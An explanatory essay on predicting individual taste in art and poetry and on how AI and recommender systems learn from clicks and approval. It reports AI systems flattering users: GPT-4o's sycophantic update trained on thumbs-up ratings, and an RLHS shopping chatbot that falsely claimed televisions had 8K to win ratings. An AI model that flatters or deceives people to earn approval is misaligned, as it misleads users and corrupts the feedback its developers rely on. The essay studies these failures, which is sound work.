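*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction and tests the results with human readers. Three professional annotators compared its outputs with those of the same model before this training, and preferred the trained version 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had independently chosen the trained version 70.5% of the time, so they were mostly responding to the same qualities in the texts. This is good evidence that training of this kind can produce stories people prefer. But a four-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline,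 and the annotators judged one pair at a time, so their preferences don't show whether they would want to read twenty stories by the trained model.

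## Predicting one person's taste

Information about each reader could raise the noise ceiling for the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, but only if they disagreed because their tastes differ, and not because they were wavering or choosing carelessly.

### Separating taste from noise

To tell taste from noise, researchers ask people to judge the same things twice. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, did this with photographs of faces. He calls the standards on which people agree "shared taste", and a person's repeatable disagreement with them "private taste". For example, the faces of Peter, Paul and Mary might get average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, while Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7. If she gives Mary another 7 a week later, the rating probably reflects her taste rather than a whim.

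In Hönekopp's first experiment, 31 people rated 77 faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later. He split the variance of the ratings, a measure of how much they differ, by source. Differences between faces on which people agreed made up 34% of the variance, people's stable personal reactions to particular faces 33%, and random inconsistency 18%. Most of the rest came from some people giving higher ratings to every face, which could mean that they liked the faces more or just that they used the scale differently. Private taste therefore made up 49% of the stable variance if these general differences don't count as taste, and 57% if they do. In two more experiments with other faces and raters, private taste made up 56% and 44% without counting the general differences.

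These figures suggest that, leaving aside general differences between raters, the faces' average ratings could explain about 40% of the variation in one person's ratings, and that adding the person's private taste could raise this to about 78%.

A model can predict average ratings almost perfectly and still predict individuals' ratings badly, because averages can be reliable even when individuals hardly agree. Since two large groups of raters produce nearly the same average ratings of faces, many researchers had believed that people largely agree about them. But Hönekopp calculates that if 80 people's ratings correlate with each other at only 0.10, the reliability of their averages is still 0.90. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, two random halves of the participants gave pictures average beauty ratings that correlated at 0.976, while individuals' ratings correlated with each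 other at about 0.40.

### Less agreement about art

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used Hönekopp's method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. Private taste made up 75% of taste for the artworks and 40% for the faces. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about paintings and architecture. Each person's own ratings were about equally stable in every category, so the disagreement about paintings isn't just a result of people being less sure of their opinions.

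People in that research also pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite pictures on the screen, and this measure showed the same pattern. Low agreement means that one person's favourite artwork is a poor guide to what another will think of it, and the other person may well like it too. *Beautiful nature* (2018), the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' announcement of the results, overstates this by claiming that one person's favourite was likely to be another's least favourite.

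One explanation is that people agree about pictures that mean similar things to them. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin, in which people agreed much more about real-world images than about abstract ones. Most people have similar associations with a beach, but an abstract image can remind each of them of something different.

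However, the private share depends heavily on which items researchers choose. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but the middling faces differed less in ways that everyone noticed, and the extreme faces differed more. The 75% for abstract art could also fall if researchers added a hundred paintings that nearly everybody dislikes. A system that recommends poems will usually raise the private share, because once it has removed the poems almost nobody likes, most of the remaining stable variation in people's ratings will come from private taste.

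### Predicting who will like a painting

*Aesthetic preference for art can be predicted* describes an early success, a model that O'Doherty, Iigaya and others published in 2021. It predicted how much people would like a painting from a weighted combination of low-level features, such as colour, and high-level ones, such as how abstract the painting was. A common set of features predicted ratings both within and across individuals. But in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, O'Doherty said the method had not explained the preferences unique to each person, which may depend on a painting's meaning or on the person's past.

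Later models relied less on researchers to choose features. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* retrained an object-recognition neural network to predict ratings of art. Nobody specified which features mattered, but features similar to those in the 2021 model could be found in the network's layers. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* predicted how beautiful viewers found two films, *Home* and *Loving Vincent*, from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers also worked for others, though less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings.

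A picture alone may not contain enough information to predict whether a particular person will like it. *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues, 2023) found that people preferred artworks they considered relevant to themselves. A harbour scene may move a woman because her father worked on the docks, which a model cannot infer from the pixels.

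More recent systems collect information about the person. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) uses models trained on both pictures and text. For each user, it fits a simple formula that predicts a rating from the model's internal description of a picture. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) aims to predict taste from fewer ratings by choosing informative pictures and drawing on information from people with similar tastes. It separates how much the public disagrees about a picture from how far one user departs from the consensus, a distinction similar to Hönekopp's.

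*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to interview each person about their taste, then builds a predictor from the answers. The system beat every other predictor in the experiment, including people, especially on pictures the person rated highly. Beating people may be easier than it sounds, since someone guessing a stranger's ratings may rely on their own taste. According to the paper, interviews can also miss tastes that people can't put into words.

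### What pooling hides

Most reward models learn from many people's comparisons at once. Suppose 60 readers gain 1 from a plain poem and nothing from an ornate one, while 40 gain 5 from the ornate poem and nothing from the plain one. If each reader compares the two, the plain poem wins 60 to 40, and a reward model gives it the higher score. But sending everyone the plain poem produces a total gain of 60, and sending everyone the ornate poem produces 200.

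As with the durian ratings, adding up these gains assumes that everyone uses the same scale. If a gain of 5 for the 40 readers equals a gain of 1 for the others, the ornate poem's total gain is only 40. Comparisons can't show whether the scales match, because they record which poem a reader prefers but not by how much. A developer who knows each reader's taste can often avoid this problem by sending each reader the poem they prefer, which gives everyone the most they could get from either poem. The problem remains if the developer can offer only one poem, for example on a poster.

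With more than two poems, pooling can also misrepresent the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't in the model's data, such as who the rater is or what she believes about authorship. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the options it could face.

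When developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula to data in which every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores make each poem's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Poems with more wins therefore get higher scores, regardless of which poems they beat.

Suppose the developer adds a comic poem. The 60 readers rank the plain poem first, then the ornate one, then the comic one. The other 40 rank the ornate poem first, then the comic one, then the plain one.

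| Poem | Wins against plain | Wins against ornate | Wins against comic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ornate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Comic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The ornate poem now gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 58% of readers will choose it over the plain one. Only 40% do, and no reader has changed their mind about those two poems. If all 100 readers had ranked the comic poem last, the plain poem would have stayed ahead, with an average of 80% to the ornate poem's 70%. A developer can therefore change which of two poems a system scores higher just by changing the other poems they are compared with.

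Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose that reward models predict a distribution of scores for each option instead of one score. A wide distribution indicates that people may disagree about a poem, so the developer can collect more information or choose a poem that few readers would dislike. But the distribution doesn't show which readers like the ornate poem. To predict that, the model needs information about each reader.

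### Letting users state their criteria

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such disagreement in 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The requests were creative or everyday ones that didn't depend on technical accuracy, and the largest category, at 18%, was creative writing and literature. Users picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons, but two annotators who checked a sample of 50 found both answers acceptable over 92% of the time.

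The best existing reward model that Jia and colleagues tested scored 84% on RewardBench 2, a general test, but about 69% on these comparisons. To find out why, they had GPT-4o read each pair of answers and suggest why someone might prefer each one. Overall, the reasons for preferring winning answers were no different from those for preferring losing ones. For example, some users seemed to want detail and others brevity. Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preferences on such requests.

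That is plausible, but the same user might want a long answer about planning a holiday and a short one about naming a cat. Also, no user in the data judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from stable taste.

Jia and colleagues then trained customisable reward models, which take a written criterion, such as a wish for concise answers, along with the request and two answers. These models picked the answer the criterion described 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading the same pairs of answers, and in half of the examples built this way, the criterion described the answer the user had rejected. The test therefore shows that a model can accurately apply a criterion it is given, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what a person will choose, and users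 still have to know what they want and describe it well.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that uses data about one person to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made twins of people who had answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then gave 1,784 people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies, on subjects including creativity, storytelling and politics.

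The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Accuracy is scored by how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629, and the language model with no personal information scored 0.734. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and political party, scored 0.746. Also giving twins hundreds of the person's answers made no significant difference.

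A twin can score high on this measure without any information about individuals. Suppose equal numbers of readers rate a story 4, 5 and 6. A twin that always answers 5 has an accuracy of 0.89, but its answers don't show who liked the story most. Correlations across people are a better test of whether twins capture such differences. The average correlation was about 0.20 for the full twins, compared with 0.145 for the demographic twins. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers explained about 4% of the variation between people.

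Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers:

- Insufficient individuation, meaning that twins differ too little from one another.
- Stereotyping, or relying too much on what is typical of a person's demographic group.
- Representation bias, which makes twins more faithful for some groups of people than for others.
- Ideological biases.
- Hyper-rationality, or answering more rationally than people do.

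Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap between accuracy and correlation. Across 17 tasks, different models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people on single questions were below 0.30. Correlations across questions for the same person were much higher, but these are easier to achieve, because a twin can do well by giving the answers that nearly everyone gives. *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior* predicted each person's responses to art with an average correlation of 0.55 from responses to other art, and 0.35 from responses to faces, but some of that success may also come from shared taste.

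Zhang and Ma also found that the relevance of information mattered more than the amount. When they predicted answers to a personality test, a small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as all the data they had. Peng and colleagues' twins had a lot of information about people's personalities and economic preferences, but that may be of little use for predicting which stories they like. A twin built from a reader's reactions to poems could better predict her taste in poems.

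*Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) used information much closer to the choices being predicted. The researchers built twins of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, giving each twin up to 1,000 of the user's posts and comments. They then found 163 reviews in which a user compared two features, such as two kinds of screen, and said which was better. Each twin predicted the user's preference from earlier posts only. The paper reports 87.73% accuracy, which would be 143 correct answers, but also gives the number of correct answers as 149, which would be 91.4%.

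Even the lower figure is impressive, but its only baseline is random guessing. If most users preferred the same screen, a model that always named the popular one would also do well. A user who had already called 4K resolution overrated may also have repeated himself, in which case the twin only had to find the earlier comment. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the twins' choices directly with the users' own. The reviews are stated preferences, and there are no human answers to compare with the twins' later choices between complete monitors.

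### Past choices or written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI what someone wants. Each of the 267 participants made 13 choices between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the same person's instructions. Both then predicted which lottery that person would choose in each of 13 new pairs. The AI's decisions could determine participants' bonuses, so they had a reason to take care.

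| What the AI received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 past choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her past choices | 73% |

Past choices correctly predicted about 0.4 more choices out of 13 than written instructions did, a small but statistically reliable difference. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the instructions. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap largely to people's difficulty in writing down what they want, since AI-written instructions did almost as well as the past choices. The AI's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's.

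Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. People were poor at telling which worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two AIs to decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, not significantly better than chance.

All of these choices were between lotteries, which are much simpler than poems because they consist only of prizes and probabilities, all of which the AI knew. A standard economic model that estimates how much each person dislikes risk predicted 75% of the new choices, about as well as the AI did from the same information. Nobody has a comparably short list of what matters in a poem, and a reader's taste for rhyme may reveal nothing about her taste for jokes. Two choices would therefore probably be much less useful for predicting her taste in poetry.

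People probably also have difficulty describing their preferences among poems, perhaps more than among gambles. Someone can write "take the safer option unless the other pays much more on average", but it is hard to explain why one elegy is moving and another is sentimental. An interview may help by asking a reader about poems she has already read. People may also misjudge which method serves them best, so a developer could test both methods on held-back choices and tell each reader the result.

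A reader who cares about provenance can easily write "Only send me poems by people", but an AI could hardly learn this from her choices between unsigned poems. The lottery experiment couldn't show this advantage of instructions. Her choices and her instruction would conflict if she had mostly picked machine-written poems without knowing it. When an AI in Ellis and Huang's experiment received both choices and instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. With the unsigned poems, the AI should follow the instruction, because the reader is in the same position as the critics of AI art who picked AI-made favourites.

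## What deployed systems learn from clicks and approval

The systems that choose what millions of people read and hear learn mostly from behaviour, such as clicking, lingering or pressing a thumbs-up button, and rarely receive written instructions. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes. A developer who ranks posts this way treats engagement as a revealed preference.

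### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a developer to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. She may love chips, or she may hope the host will take the bowl away. If he goes by what she ate, he will refill it, even if he only wants to please her.

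Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item, and a considered self, which knows what her time is worth. It uses four numbers:

- v is the value of each item to her considered self while she still wants to read.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes her carry on by impulse, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

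On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to trigger her impulsive self. In the meantime she reads another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her, so she loses W on each. Therefore

items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose the items are poems, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five poems and gains 1 from each.

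| Moreishness (p) | Poems read per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Visits are longest when p is 5/6, when she reads ten poems and gains nothing. When p is 0.9, a visit would last 14 poems and leave her 4 worse off than staying away. Her considered self decides whether to visit, so she stops coming. A developer who sees only the length of her visits would see it rise steadily as p increases, then drop to zero.

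Longer visits can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875 because the poems hold her interest for longer, she reads eight poems and gains 8. She also reads eight when p is 0.75 and q is 0.8, but then she gains only 2. The developer can't tell from the length of her visit which has happened.

Moreishness is not always bad, since poems that are hard to put down may also be better. If v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the reader does best when p is about 0.55, with a net value of about 6.5. A developer who wants the longest visits would still raise p too far, to about 0.9, where the reader again gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement works well when no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value.

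The formula for the number of items doesn't include v, which makes preferences about provenance especially hard to detect. Suppose p is 0.75 and the reader finds out that a machine wrote the poems, which lowers v from 2 to 1.7. Her net value falls from 2 to 0.5, but she still reads eight poems per visit. If v fell to 1.5, her net value would be negative and she would leave for good. The developer would see no change until she left, and would have no record of why.

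Kleinberg and colleagues built this model to show what can happen, not to measure how often it does. They also assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. If a reader stays for three more comic poems than she intended and laughs at all of them, the model counts this as a loss, while a measure of experienced utility would count the laughter. The model also assumes that she correctly predicts how a visit will go on average. Someone who underestimates how tempting the next poem will be could keep visiting at a loss.

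### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

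The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents. Readers felt more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including anger (0.27), happiness (0.12), sadness and anxiety.

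Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to stated preferences, even though Twitter's own tests found that it makes people spend more time on the site. Their conclusion seems right for political tweets but too strong for the feed as a whole. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests a possible explanation, which is that political tweets may be more likely than other tweets to keep people reading when they would rather stop.

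Milli and colleagues then reranked each user's twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten she had said she most wanted. This version contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection, and more happiness. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards her own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

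Users probably weren't just giving the survey respectable answers while clicking on what they really liked, because then they would likely have rejected insults aimed at their opponents too, and they didn't. The results for the reranked version are preliminary. Users had already rated every tweet in it, whereas a working feed would have to predict their answers for tweets they hadn't seen. The engagement algorithm had also picked about half of the tweets, so users had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

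### An update that users liked

Chatbot developers can ask users directly whether they approve of a reply. ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, lets them give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That month, OpenAI used these ratings in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

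OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed of the company's two accounts. Developers had trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, including ones for whether replies were correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and included more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

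Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 2 and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal scores the frank reply 0 and the flattering one 3. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 1.8 to 1.2. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by the same margin. The two replies tie at 25%, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

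OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had been trained to win. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

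Approval data can therefore accurately predict what users will approve of and still be a bad guide to what helps them. A user who is furious with her brother may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side, and regret the message she sends him an hour later. The thumbs-up records how the reply felt when she read it. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account explains how the company would measure long-term satisfaction.

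OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy, try new models on volunteers first, and block a release over the model's personality even when the numbers looked good. These changes give more weight to the judgement of people who spend a long time with a model. But the accounts are weak evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It had changed several things at once and published no results separating their effects.

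### Protests at GPT-4o's withdrawal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within five days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers (Clubic, *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures (National Herald, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*).

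*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the percentages describe the campaign better than they describe ChatGPT's users.

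A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship, creating things together and loss. A similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Part of the anger was therefore about the company's behavior, which no model of people's taste in chatbots would predict.

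Some researchers think people suffer a real loss when a chatbot they are attached to changes or disappears. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that people become attached to a chatbot much as they do to another person, particularly when they are distressed and lack company. A company can then change the chatbot's personality or remove it without their consent. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, users described their companions as unrecognisable after the move to GPT-5. On this view, developers should respect the attachment as they would other things people have built their lives around.

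Others regard the attachment as a product of how developers trained the model. Training that rewards replies people approve of may also reward replies that make them attached. Their protests would then be more a result of the training than independent evidence that the model was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the new model does worse. It also reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal.

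The second view can't rest on the sycophantic update alone, because OpenAI had withdrawn that update more than three months before the protests began. But OpenAI had used thumbs ratings to shape its models more generally, so approval could still have contributed to GPT-4o's warmth. The view also fits some protesters better than others, since someone who had spent months learning to get good ideas from GPT-4o had a practical reason to object. People may also dislike losing any model they are used to. When OpenAI announced the retirement of a later model, GPT-5.6, users again complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

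The two views are compatible, since a training signal can produce an attachment that matters to the person who has it. Whether a developer should respect a preference seems to depend less on how it arose than on whether the user would stand by it if she knew how the developer had trained the model, and whether her life went better with it. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that such attachments improve users' lives, because participants grew more attached to warm models without any measurable benefit to their health. But the trial assigned participants a model for a month, while some GPT-4o users had chosen theirs and used it for much longer. Posts written in the week users lost GPT-4o can't establish whether they would stand by their attachment or whether it improved their lives.

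### Warmth, or this particular model

OpenAI responded to the protests by making its newer models better at creative work and letting users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. These changes would satisfy people who wanted GPT-4o for its style, but they may not satisfy someone like the user Clubic quotes, who said that without GPT-4o, his companion "Rui" was no longer Rui. He seems to have an unusual preference about provenance, in that he cares which machine the words come from. He might value even a perfect imitation less than the original, as Newman and Bloom's participants did with a perfect duplicate of a painting.

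People who choose GPT-4o every day could have either preference. A researcher could try to tell which by having users talk to GPT-4o and to a newer model trained to imitate it, without telling them which is which. Users who like the two equally, but still ask for GPT-4o once they know, care about more than its style. The campaign's recent demands suggest that some people do. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that eight months after the withdrawal, one campaigner asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users could then run the model without OpenAI.

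OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Clubic notes that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people. The percentage is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers and free users couldn't choose it. The figure also doesn't show how strongly the remaining users felt. An average over all users would hardly reflect a loss that mattered a great deal to one in a thousand of them.

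### Ratings after the consequences

One remedy for short-term approval is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice before they know how it will turn out. They have to predict the outcome, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. In one example, a chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it.

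Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate what the customer would do and what would happen next, such as buying the television and finding that it lacked 8K. The rating came only after this simulation. They argue that the simulation can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't raise its rating by creating false hopes.

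A language model also provided the ratings used in training. But Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

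| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The third measure is −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement and 0 if the person buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when a suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8. By this measure, people would on average have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first chatbot. Yet the first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told the good adviser from the bad one.

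This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, at least where advice can turn out to be false. It's harder to apply to poems or comfort. Liang and colleagues tested advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, but not preferences about provenance or emotional experience. They assigned participants requirements, which let them calculate how well each decision had turned out. A grieving person has no assigned requirements for a condolence letter. The simulation would also have to predict how she will feel a week later, which developers don't know. If it wrongly assumes that she doesn't care who wrote the letter, training on more simulated outcomes won't correct the mistake.

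The simplest version for provenance would need no simulation. A researcher could ask for a rating, reveal who wrote the work, and ask again. In the earlier example, readers valued the machine's poem A at 7 when it was falsely labeled as human, and the person's poem B at 6. Once they learned the truth, they valued A at only 5. A system trained on the first ratings would learn to send A with the false label, while one trained on the second ratings would learn to send B.

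The second ratings still wouldn't distinguish Ben, who cares who wrote the poem, from Ana, who cares only what she believes about who wrote it. Both would mark A down, even though the disclosure causes Ana's loss and only reveals one that Ben had already suffered. A developer who thinks people are entitled to the truth may not mind, but he can't use the ratings to justify that view.

### Surveys, reasons and origins

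Surveys are cheaper than following people over time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with the time they actually spend. In the example with the poems, a reader who wants to read five but reads eight would have read three on impulse. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using the answers mainly to find out where engagement is a good guide. For example, if readers who stay longer with elegies report being more satisfied, a developer can rely on engagement to choose which elegies to show. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test the proposal.

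Systems should not aim to eliminate unwanted reading, since a person could achieve that by never visiting. Surveys also have biases, as the hostility that remained in Milli and colleagues' reranked timeline illustrates. A survey taken right after a session measures only what the person thinks at that moment. That opinion may not last, as with the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots.

Milli and colleagues asked readers what emotions each tweet aroused, information that most feedback doesn't record. But they didn't rank tweets by those answers, and a developer who did would have to decide which feelings to favour. A reader may want an elegy to make her sad, so asking whether she was glad to have felt that way would be more informative than asking how happy she was.

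A developer could also record why raters preferred something and what they had been told about its origin. Recording what they were told would usually add only one entry to each comparison, and it would prevent the error caused by pooling blind and labelled comparisons. It wouldn't show whether raters believed the label or approved of its effect on them. Their reasons might, but reasons take time to write, and Ellis and Huang's participants had difficulty describing even how they chose between lotteries. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues tested either kind of record, and OpenAI's accounts of its training don't mention them.

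To measure long-term satisfaction, a developer would also have to contact the same people again. In January 2026, nine months after promising to give long-term satisfaction more weight, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement. It justified the decision by citing improvements to its newer models and the share of people using each one, but gave no figures on how satisfied people were after months of use. The people who lost GPT-4o could by now say whether they still miss it, who they talk to instead, and whether they are glad of the change.
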